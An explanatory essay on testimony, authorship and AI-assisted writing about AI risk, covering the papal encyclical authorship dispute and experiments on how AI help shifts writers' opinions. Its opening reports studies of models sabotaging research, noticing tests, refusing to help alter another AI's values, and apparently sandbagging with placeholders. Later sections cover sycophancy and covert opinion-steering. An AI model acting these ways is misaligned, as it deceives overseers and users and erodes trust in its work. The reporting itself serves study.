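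The finding about sabotage has important limits. A model might sabotage research only when it is very confident of getting away with it, or in circumstances that nobody tested. Models can also tell these scenarios from ordinary work when asked to, and they may behave better if they suspect a test. Unprompted, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning, so they knew less about whether it suspected a test. *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI's own summary of the Claude results, calls them "encouraging initial evidence", which seems about right.

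All four models date from 2025, and there is only a little evidence here on whether later ones refuse less. The LessWrong forum post *refusals that could become catastrophic* describes a one-day test of whether models would help substantially change another AI's values. Three Claude 4.5 models usually refused, while models from other developers usually agreed. The later Claude Opus 4.6 refused slightly less than other Claude models. The author warns that the results are noisy, because they rest on only one answer to each of three versions of a request, and that the Claude models would sometimes help if the request was worded differently.

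The other developers' models didn't always do the job properly, however. When asked to train an AI never to refuse anything, they often used placeholders instead of writing the harmful examples required, which would probably have spoiled the training. *Refusals that could become catastrophic* interprets this as a sign of some goodwill, but also raises the concern that it could develop into subtler kinds of underperformance. For someone researching a warning about AI risk, that would be worse than a refusal, because a researcher who gets a refusal knows about it and can do the work by hand or try another model, while one who gets a deliberately weak answer may publish it without noticing.

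### What a user should discount

A chatbot's percentage estimate of AI risk deserves very little weight, and no more if other chatbots agree. The estimate is mostly a summary of what people have written, and the surveys behind it are public. Someone who has already read them would count the same opinions twice by treating the chatbot's answer as further evidence. The surveys also show how much experts disagree, which the chatbot's single figure leaves out.

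The hospital doctor should be more sceptical of a model's predictions about how fast AI will grow, what it will pay or how many people will adopt it, because the experiments show a bias toward AI in such predictions. She should look up recorded numbers rather than subtract 7.52 points from every forecast, since that figure applies to a particular set of American jobs. If she reads in a model's answer that most hospitals already use AI for triage, she should find out how many have bought the software before she puts the claim in her warning.

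It would also be a mistake for her to raise a model's estimate of the risk of catastrophe on the theory that models are biased in AI's favor. A developer's commercial interest and a model's favorable attitude toward AI are reasons to suspect the estimate is too low, but a tendency to exaggerate AI's importance would push it up, and nobody knows which effect is larger. She can instead treat the estimate as more uncertain than it looks.

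## Whose statement is it? Testimony and authorship

People can make a language model's words their own by checking them and taking responsibility for them, much as a president adopts a speechwriter's words. But a model can't give them experiences they never had, and some warnings about AI rest on experience. "I work on these systems and they frighten me" is testimony, which a speaker offers on his own word, and it is worth very little if he was never frightened. Arguments and figures depend much less on who wrote them.

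The worry about authorship is separate from the worry about accuracy. Even if a chatbot's paragraph about extinction were correct in every detail, a reader could feel cheated because she wanted to know what the person who signed it thinks.

### What readers want from a writer

TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, makes a detailed case against passing off a model's text as one's own. (LLM stands for large language model, and TsviBT is the username of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2025. Its argument goes like this:

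1. When people read one another's words, they mainly want contact with the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, no such thinking lies behind a language model's text.
3. So a model's text can't do the job that human text does in communication.
4. So nobody should share it as if a person had written it, and readers shouldn't treat it that way.

The obvious reply is that readers only ever see the text. If two people publish identical essays after thinking in completely different ways, it is hard to see how the difference could matter to anyone else. TsviBT answers that text does not "screen off" thought, a phrase from probability theory. Let T be the text, M the process that produced it and C a claim that the reader cares about. The text screens off the process if

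P(C | T, M) = P(C | T)

If a reader can follow every step of a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, finding out how the text came about wouldn't change her estimate of whether the claim is true. With a report of experience, it could.

Suppose the hospital doctor's article contains the sentence "I have seen three patients go home who needed a bed." A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the triage software often makes this mistake. If the doctor wrote the sentence from memory, the chance that she would write it might be, say, 60% if the mistake is common and 5% if it is rare, so the reader's estimate should rise to 75%. But if a model made up the same sentence because the doctor had asked for a vivid opening, it would have done so however good the software was, so the estimate should stay at 20%.

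TsviBT gives practical reasons for wanting a person behind the words. Readers want writers to stake some reputation on their claims, so that readers can keep track of who is usually right. They also want to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer cross-examines a witness, and to know where a claim started. In one of his examples, David is inclined to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, Alice has only one accuser. TsviBT thinks a model's text tends to hide such connections because it summarises what people generally say without giving a source. Most of the explanations in Kauk's survey mentioned no source, which fits this complaint.

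Some LessWrong readers rejected the second step. They pointed out that a model given a hard enough problem will write code, correct its own mistakes and look up what it doesn't know. TsviBT replied that models may well share many of the mental processes involved in grammar or recalling facts, but lack the deeper ones by which people create new concepts. That claim is hard to test, and he limited it to 2025, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. As one reader wrote, even if models have minds, their text isn't *your* testimony, just as a thoughtful letter from the doctor's colleague wouldn't be the doctor's testimony.

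### Can a machine testify?

Some philosophers think testimony is special because the speaker takes responsibility for it. In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), Richard Moran distinguished believing a person from treating his words as evidence. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood whether or not anyone meant it to be. But a neighbour who says the street has flooded gives her assurance and takes responsibility for its being true. On this view, a model's output can be good evidence, like a thermometer reading, but it can't be testimony unless the model can take responsibility for it.

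Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller took a middle position in "Can Artificial Entities Assert?" (2020). They argued that machines don't assert things in the full sense, but that some of their output is "quasi-testimony", because it resembles human speech and people hold it to similar standards. This fits the way people use chatbots fairly well. Someone who gets a wrong answer complains as though the chatbot had told him something, even though no person vouched for the answer.

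Jennifer Lackey's work is the hardest to reconcile with TsviBT's first step. She imagined a devout creationist who teaches evolution to schoolchildren because she knows that the scientific evidence supports it, though she doesn't believe it herself. Lackey argued that the pupils can still learn from her that humans evolved. If so, readers can gain knowledge from reliable words even when their source doesn't hold the matching belief. But the pupils would be wrong to think their teacher believed in evolution, and readers would likewise be wrong to take a model's "I am deeply worried" as a report of how the person who posted it feels.

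### Adopting someone else's words

In "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles that people usually treat as one when they talk about a speaker. The animator voices the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person they commit to a position. When Ronald Reagan addressed Americans after the Challenger disaster in 1986, he was the animator and the principal, and Peggy Noonan was the main author. Few people would deny that the speech was still his statement. A writer who publishes a model's draft under her name can likewise be its principal.

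Most people know that presidents have speechwriters, though, whereas readers of a personal essay normally assume that the person named at the top wrote it. A speechwriter can also tell the president that a line is untrue, and can resign if the president insists on it. One LessWrong reader thought that passing off a ghostwriter's text as one's own had much the same drawbacks as passing off a model's, but that nobody had worried about it because ghostwriters cost so much more. Someone who produces 50 essays in an afternoon can't have thought carefully about all of them, and readers can't quickly tell which one he did think about.

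To adopt a model's text as her own, rather than just put her name on it, a writer should therefore understand each claim, believe it and be able to explain it without going back to the model. She should also have been willing to change anything she disagreed with. TsviBT accepts a version of this, writing that the more a person changes a model's text, "the less my objection applies, quantitatively." He expects anyone who really thinks about such a text to change a lot of it.

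Most uses of AI in writing fall between publishing its draft untouched and having it correct a comma. One of the replies to TsviBT discusses an essay by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris had used Claude Opus 4.1 to generate the essay and then edited it heavily. A reader was bothered by first-person lines, such as one about spending a lot of unsupervised time online as a teenager, because they would lose their value if Claude had invented them. Shlegeris then posted his original draft, which contained, word for word, two lines the reader had picked out. The reader accepted them as honest, and found it a "thorny question" whether Claude had generated the essay at all.

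TsviBT doubts that people need this kind of help. He argues that someone who hasn't investigated a surprising claim shouldn't post it, and that someone who has could write something better without a model. He also sees little reason to post a claim that isn't surprising. This overlooks people who investigate well but write badly. A nurse who has spent a year recording triage errors may know more about them than anyone else in the country and still struggle to write a clear page in her third language. TsviBT would rather have her rough version, because readers can often work out what a person is trying to say. Patient forum readers may manage that, but a newspaper editor with 200 submissions would probably stop after a paragraph.

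He would also rather see the prompt than the text a model made from it. For Shumer's essay, that would have meant the articles and interview answers Shumer gave Claude. A few people would have found this material more revealing than the essay, but it would not have reached tens of millions of people, as the essay did.

In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators tried to turn the idea of adoption into a rule. Their "Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong" told people who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, enough time to read the text several times and edit it substantially. It also told them to leave out anything they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Text that didn't meet this standard could go in a collapsible section, so that readers would know what it was before opening it.

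At that rate, Shumer would have had to spend about 100 minutes on his essay, and he says he spent far longer. But time is a crude measure, because a person can spend an hour polishing a claim he never checked, and an expert may see in ten seconds that a paragraph is right. The requirement to verify and understand everything is closer to what readers need, but moderators can't tell whether a writer has met it. The rule about style is the easiest to enforce and the least important, since style doesn't affect whether a claim is true.

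### Reports and arguments

A LessWrong reader compared two imaginary posts to show when the source of a text matters. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Anyone with a computer could confirm that this number instead leads back to itself, so it wouldn't matter whether a model had found it. The other post collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model made up the accounts, the post is worthless. Whether readers can tell that a model wrote the post doesn't matter in either case.

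Warnings about AI usually combine testimony, which readers must take on trust, with arguments they can assess for themselves. When Shumer described coming back to a finished app, readers had to take his word for it. The soundness of his advice to build up savings doesn't depend on who phrased it. Much of the persuasiveness of Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic came from his having worked there, so readers would have learned much less from the same sentences if a stranger's chatbot had produced them.

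Expert judgement falls between a calculation readers can check and a report of something the expert saw. People give weight to Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk because he has spent years on the subject and they assume he thought about the number. If he had copied it from a model, Kauk's survey would be a better source.

Even a sound argument benefits from a person who vouches for it. Readers can check the steps of the earlier triage calculation much more easily than they can search the hospital for a second nurse whom the model left out. When the doctor signs the calculation, she also tells readers that she has made that search.

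### The pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), on May 25, 2026. The roughly 43,000-word letter warns that AI could deepen inequality, weaken human relationships and concentrate power, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. People soon asked whether AI had helped write it. Snopes traced the rumour to a researcher's Substack post, which the technology site The Verge then amplified.

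The post was Linch Zhang's *Claude, Author of the Humanitas*. The title alludes to Jorge Luis Borges's story about Pierre Menard, a Frenchman who sets out to write passages identical to ones in *Don Quixote*. Borges's narrator solemnly explains that Menard's words mean something different from Cervantes's. TsviBT makes the same point about identical texts, though Borges presents it as a joke.

Zhang first looked at style, and counted 127 long dashes and six shorter ones in the English text. *Fratelli Tutti*, an encyclical by Pope Francis that is about 50% longer, has 46 dashes, so Leo's text uses them over four times as often. "Genuinely", which Claude uses often, appears nine times in Leo's text and at most three times in any other encyclical Zhang checked. He also noticed many groups of three parallel words or phrases, but that evidence is weaker because he had Claude count them and because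 Benedict XVI's encyclicals also contain many.

He then used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text came from AI. Other people also used it and got very different results.

| Text | What Pangram classed as AI |
|---|---|
| First 20 paragraphs of the encyclical (Zhang) | 11% |
| "First part" of the encyclical | 62% |
| Sample of about 2,000 words (The Verge) | 46% |
| Whole encyclical (for Snopes) | 4%, plus 2% AI-assisted |
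| First 20 paragraphs of each of the four previous encyclicals (Zhang) | 0% |
| Leo's speech at the launch (Zhang) | 0% |

Adnkronos' *Papa Leone XIV, sollevato sospetto uso di IA nell'enciclica* gives the figures for the first part and for The Verge's sample. Spider's Web's *Certyfikat "człowieczeństwa" dla papieża. Zaskakująca reakcja na internetowe plotki* (2026) gives the result for the whole text, in which Pangram flagged eight passages.

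We should expect some of this variation, because people looking for AI will test the most suspicious pages. But the results are not all consistent. Six percent of 43,000 words is about 2,600. If the "first part" was a fifth of the encyclical, 62% of it would be about 5,300 words, twice as many as Pangram flagged in the whole document. So unless that part was much shorter, Pangram's result for a passage depends on how much surrounding text it receives. Anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which text was tested.

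Pangram's developer claims that it wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000. Even if that is true of ordinary writing, the rate could be higher for unusual texts. The eight flagged passages are also not independent evidence if the same drafter wrote them in the same formal style. The Next Web's *To prove the anti-AI Pope’s words were human, his camp used AI* notes that detectors flag some people because AI learned to write like them. The clean results for earlier encyclicals help Zhang's case, but less than they seem to, because those texts are old and famous and Pangram may have been trained on them or something close to them. Obscure religious documents from before 2022 would be a fairer comparison.

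Another possible explanation is that people wrote the encyclical in one language and used AI to translate it. National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* reports that a Vatican official told reporters there was "no original" version, and explains that such documents usually draw on contributors of many nationalities. Zhang tested this explanation too. Pangram flagged the Italian version even more than the English one. When he had three models translate an Italian passage of *Fratelli Tutti* into English, Pangram classed all three translations as human. One passage is a small test, and Pangram may be less accurate in Italian, but translation alone doesn't look like a good explanation.

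Zhang's evidence makes it plausible that somebody used Claude on parts of the text, but it is much weaker evidence of how they used it. A drafter who asked Claude for comments and accepted its suggestions could end up with the same dashes and adverbs as one who asked it for whole paragraphs. Zhang guessed that the help went well beyond fixing typos, but that people wrote most of the arguments and the theology. He suspected Vatican staff, not Leo, of using Claude, and acknowledged that nobody could settle the matter without an explanation from the Vatican. The Next Web reported in July that the Vatican had never confirmed the claim and that nobody had proved it.

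Spider's Web appears to have been mistaken when it reported that the Vatican had answered the accusations by having the encyclical certified as human work. The announcement from the certifier, Proudly Human (2026), is about *Maps of Hope*, a collection of Leo's speeches and writings published the same week. According to CathNews (2026), the firm's founder, Alan Finkel, had approached the Australian university that compiled the book and offered to check it.

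Readers therefore can't learn anything about the encyclical from the certificate. The process is still interesting because it combines testimony with a test. Authors prove their identity and sign a declaration that AI didn't write the first draft or any of the sentences, and the firm then runs the text through four or five detectors. The detectors may be wrong, but if the declaration is false, an identifiable person has lied.

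### What AI help would do to the encyclical's authority

An encyclical's authority has never depended on the pope choosing every word. In *To Dwell in Possibility* (Spadaro and Jacobson, 2026), the papal adviser Antonio Spadaro says that an encyclical isn't "authored the way an essay is". He describes it as a pope's official act of teaching, which draws on Vatican departments, theologians, scientists and, this time, AI engineers. The German Jesuit Oswald von Nell-Breuning wrote most of *Quadragesimo Anno*, which Pius XI issued in 1931, and Catholics still treat it as Pius's teaching. In Goffman's terms, the pope is the principal even when someone else is the author.

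If Vatican staff used AI to find sources, polish sentences or criticise a draft, the encyclical's authority would hardly change. Drafting from human notes would be closer to what Nell-Breuning did. But wording matters more in a papal document than in most others. *Lumen Gentium*, a 1964 text of the Second Vatican Council, asks Catholics to follow the pope's official teaching according to his evident intention. It says that this intention shows in the type of document, how often he repeats the teaching and his manner of speaking. If Claude chose an emphatic phrase and nobody thought about it, theologians could later take the teaching to be firmer than Leo intended.

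If a model had supplied some of the arguments, Leo could still have adopted them after his advisers checked them against the Church's tradition. The document would have a serious problem only if a model had supplied the conclusion and Leo had signed it without forming a view, which is far more than Zhang alleges. In that case it would still formally be an encyclical, but readers couldn't learn from it what the pope thought about AI.

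Readers who aren't Catholic have less at stake. They can judge the encyclical's arguments as they would anyone else's, and they have other evidence that Leo is worried about AI, including his speech at the launch. They could fairly ask whether he is being consistent, since Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026) reported that in February he told priests not to use AI to write homilies. But a homily is closer to personal testimony. A congregation expects to hear what its own priest has to say, whereas nobody who knows how the Vatican works expects a pope to write an encyclical alone.

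### What disclosure costs a writer

A writer could avoid most of these disputes by telling readers how she used AI, but people tend to trust her less when she does. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this in all 13 experiments in "The Transparency Dilemma" (2025), which involved more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor about 16% less if he disclosed using AI for grading. Investors trusted a company about 18% less if it disclosed using AI in its advertising, and clients trusted a graphic designer about 20% less. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear, and it didn't depend on whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

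Schilke and Reimann think the reason is that people see using AI as illegitimate, a departure from how the work is supposed to be done. This fits the encyclical dispute, in which critics were less concerned with whether any flagged sentence was false.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. A writer who cares only about her reputation would therefore compare the damage from admitting it with the damage from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. If exposure did twice as much damage as disclosure, for example, she would do better on average to keep quiet whenever the chance of getting caught was below one half. Many writers seem to have made roughly this calculation, if Shipper is right that most of those who use AI don't mention it. This is bad for readers, who then have to rely on detectors and guesswork.

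Readers can lose trust in a writer they merely suspect of using AI, even if nobody has disclosed its use. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2019) showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants trusted the hosts about equally whether they believed that AI or people had written all the profiles. When they thought the set was mixed, they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they suspected of being AI-written. Warnings about AI are now a similar mix, so people who write their own may lose readers' trust because they use long dashes.

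More precise disclosure might help. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling it "false". Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to readers' assumption that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. So the doctor might do better to say that she saw the three patients herself and that a model shortened her paragraphs than to put "written with AI" at the bottom. This probably wouldn't remove the penalty, because Schilke and Reimann found one with every wording they tried.

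An argument that readers trust less isn't necessarily less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly 95% of the participants who saw one believed it.

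The two sets of results are compatible, because Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person while Gallegos and colleagues measured agreement with an argument. None of these experiments tested a warning about AI, where readers may find the use of AI more jarring. But they suggest that a writer who argues for safety tests from public evidence can disclose AI's help without making her argument much less persuasive. An engineer who asks the public to believe his account of what he saw inside a company risks more by disclosing such help, so he has more reason to write that account himself.

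## How writing with AI changes the writer's own judgement

Writing with AI can change what people say, and sometimes what they believe, without their noticing. In experiments, people approved AI drafts that made them seem more extreme than their own writing did, and assistants that favoured one side moved their users' opinions toward it. Checking and believing a model's words may therefore not be enough to make them the writer's own, because the model may have influenced the belief. But using AI has also helped people drop false beliefs and make better forecasts. It seems to help most when its information is accurate and people do the thinking and writing themselves.

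### Delegation, deference and loss of skill

Delegation means handing over a task while keeping your own idea of what counts as success. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often chatbots lie to the people supervising them. He writes a definition of a lie, scores 100 conversations himself and has a model score another 5,000. If the model's scores are badly wrong, he has a good chance of noticing, because he knows what a correct score looks like.

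Deference means accepting an AI's output without judging for oneself whether it is right. The same researcher defers if he asks the model whether his results mean that future systems will escape human control and copies the answer into his conclusion. People routinely defer to doctors and pilots, often sensibly. But readers of a warning assume that the person giving it has judged the danger himself, and the researcher hasn't judged whether future systems will escape control.

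Loss of skill happens more slowly. After three years of letting a model summarise every safety test he reads about, a researcher may no longer be able to spot a badly designed one. He might still believe he was delegating, but he would be deferring to the model because he would have no view of his own about what a good test looks like.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that comes close to measuring deference. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Some of them may have honestly reconsidered rather than deferred.

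The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. There is less evidence about writing. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) warned of "cognitive debt" after finding weaker connections between brain areas in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. But the weaker connections may reflect an easier task rather than a loss of ability.

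### "A human approved every word"

People often defend AI-assisted text by saying that a human approved every word. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this approval protects against such distortion.

In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals from a pool of 100, on subjects such as immigration, healthcare and climate policy. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then received either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and produced its own paragraph. Participants had to edit this paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would use to explain their view to someone.

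The writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI might have helped. This let Röttger and colleagues compare how the same writer came across with and without AI. They left out cases where writers preferred their own version, since those writers presumably wouldn't have used the AI's. With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their political opinions by 4.5 points out of 100, more confident by 7.8, more optimistic by 9.6, and very slightly less fearful.

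Writers who seemed unusually unsure in their own paragraphs gained the most apparent confidence, 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for those who already seemed very confident. This could be a particular problem for warnings about AI, because careful writers often have good reason to hesitate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but doesn't much trust that figure, might approve a paragraph that makes her sound sure.

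A shift of 4.5 points is small for any one writer. But the three models changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, so the shifts wouldn't cancel out across thousands of writers.

The size of the change depended on how much the writer gave the model. The table shows the average change, ignoring direction, across 20 of the readers' ratings, and the closest level of assistance on the six-step scale.

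| What the model received | Closest level of assistance | Average change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | Supplying the arguments | 10.5 |
| A list of reasons | Drafting from a human's points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to improve | Polishing language | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to rewrite | Polishing language | 4.8 |

Röttger and colleagues then tested warnings in a follow-up with 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up message saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings made no reliable difference to how often writers edited or which version they preferred, even though most writers in the main study had disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme.

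Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. A better method was to generate several paragraphs and have a program pick the one it predicted would change the writer's apparent position least. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers then preferred the AI's version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Writers seem to like some of the qualities that make them sound extreme, such as confidence.

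So a writer can approve every word of a text that gives readers a different impression than her own words would have. She can easily approve a sentence because nothing in it looks wrong, without asking whether she would have said it. But some of the shift may be an improvement. The comparison was between two texts, not between a text and the writer's real opinion, and someone who strongly supports a ban but writes timidly might come across more accurately with AI's help.

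The study was about UK politics, not AI risk, and its participants had little at stake. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more carefully when their reputation or job depends on the text. A researcher signing a public warning would probably edit more carefully too, but the study can't show how much difference this would make.

Writers can also gain by leaving the AI's version alone. In later experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers with slightly more real money than unassisted ones, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both advantages were larger where AI had done more to change the impression the writer made. Since people trust a writer less when she discloses using AI, these gains give her another reason not to disclose it.

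Researchers disagree about how AI changes a text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question, which seems to contradict Röttger's result. The tasks may explain the difference, because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model a position to argue for. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays when asked only to correct the grammar. By contrast, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept the core content of texts they polished but made the style more uniform. These two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Abdulhai and colleagues compared essays by converting them into lists of numbers, which can reflect wording as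 well as meaning. Still, a writer who asks a model to correct only her grammar has reason to check whether it also changed her claims.

### Assistants that take a side

An AI assistant that favours one side can change writers' own views, though people can also approve a distorted paragraph without changing their minds. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others used an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

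Participants were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue for the side their assistant's suggestions supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant made positive suggestions about social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the bias. When the suggestions supported a participant's own view, only 10% thought they were unbalanced.

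Laziness explains only part of the effect on what people wrote. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. People who choose to write slowly may be harder to influence anyway, so this difference doesn't prove that slowing down helps.

Jakesch and colleagues had to ask people after the task what they had thought before it, and the assistant seemed to affect those answers too. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues avoided this problem in one of two later experiments, which involved 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

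In one experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an AI assistant that made suggestions in favour of testing. The suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments as a list did. Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions shifted in that direction.

In the other experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI assistant again moved toward the assistant's, while those of people who wrote alone didn't move. Warning participants about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

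The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade. If it lasts, it could matter beyond the individual writer, because many people use the same few models. "AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues" (*Science News*) raises the possibility that one biased model could move a population's position on a policy.

The Transmitter considers the objection that participants didn't understand the technology well enough. People who write about AI risk usually understand it better. But the warnings gave participants the most relevant fact, that their assistant was biased, and knowing this didn't protect them. Expertise in the subject might protect people better, because an expert can think of arguments the assistant leaves out.

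In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues investigated how the influence happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, showing each a replay of their session, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

In one study, AI suggestions first drew writers' attention away from their own half-formed ideas. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writers then decided whether to keep a suggestion, mostly by asking themselves whether they agreed with it. When they kept one, they added examples from their own lives or changed a few words, and it came to feel like their own. They felt in control throughout because they could reject any suggestion, but they could choose only among the ideas the assistant offered.

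One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong." The same could happen to someone comparing the risks and benefits of medical AI if the model keeps suggesting new risks. Every sentence she accepts could be true, and the article would still be more alarming than she intended.

The sessions fit this account. Participants had about four times the odds of covering a topic after seeing at least one suggestion about it. Counting only the words they typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These figures may overstate the influence, because an assistant that continues people's sentences will often suggest topics they were already heading toward. However, participants were randomly assigned a positive or critical assistant, and the two groups also wrote about different topics.

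All these experiments used deliberately biased assistants, and most tested suggestions that appeared as people typed. A chatbot that answers only when asked interrupts less. It may also be less biased, although models do have their own biases about AI.

### Assistants that agree with the user

Those biased assistants argued for the same side no matter who used them, but a sycophantic assistant argues for the user's side, so it could push people with different opinions further apart.

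A chatbot that agrees with whoever is using it can make people more confident in opposite views. Suppose one woman thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 3%. Each explains her view to the same chatbot, which praises her reasoning and adds a few arguments for it. If each treats the replies as evidence, so that the first doubles her odds of a catastrophe after each one and the second halves hers, three replies will move their estimates to 77% and about 0.4%. The chatbot's agreement should not have changed either estimate, because it would have agreed with either woman whatever the truth was. They should have changed their minds only if the arguments it added were good and new to them.

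Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how people react to different amounts of sycophancy. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the objective version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the ordinary version no special instructions. They first tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 Americans each talked with one of the versions about three policies, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

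| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which the user was less confident | Discussions after which the user's opinion was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 26.4% |

People found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and they trusted it less than the ordinary version, by about half a point out of five. They may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. Either way, a writer who picks the chatbot she likes best may well choose one that gives in too easily.

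The objective version also left more people less confident, which can be useful to someone about to publish a warning. But the study gives only weak support to the idea that sycophancy hardens opinions, because people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. The figures in the last column fit the idea better, but Naveed and Fain present them only as a description, and the strongly sycophantic version did no worse than the ordinary one. The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, which would make any difference harder to find. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain's discussions didn't cover AI risk, but the same thing could plausibly happen in conversations about it.

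In another test, Naveed and Fain asked the ordinary version for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a comment from the user. Leaving out ties, the feedback was more positive 94.7% of the time when the user said she really liked the work, and 79.5% of the time when she said she had written it. This suggests that someone who wants honest criticism of her warning should not tell the AI that she likes it or that she wrote it.

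### When AI improves people's judgement

Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. In "Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI" (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

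The same ability can mislead people. In "Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies" (2026), Costello and other colleagues removed the safeguards from GPT-4o and told it to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. The model raised belief in the theories about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them, which suggests requiring accuracy gives people some protection. But this protection is weaker on questions such as whether future AI systems will keep the goals people give them, because a model can mislead people on such questions without saying anything a fact-checker could call false.

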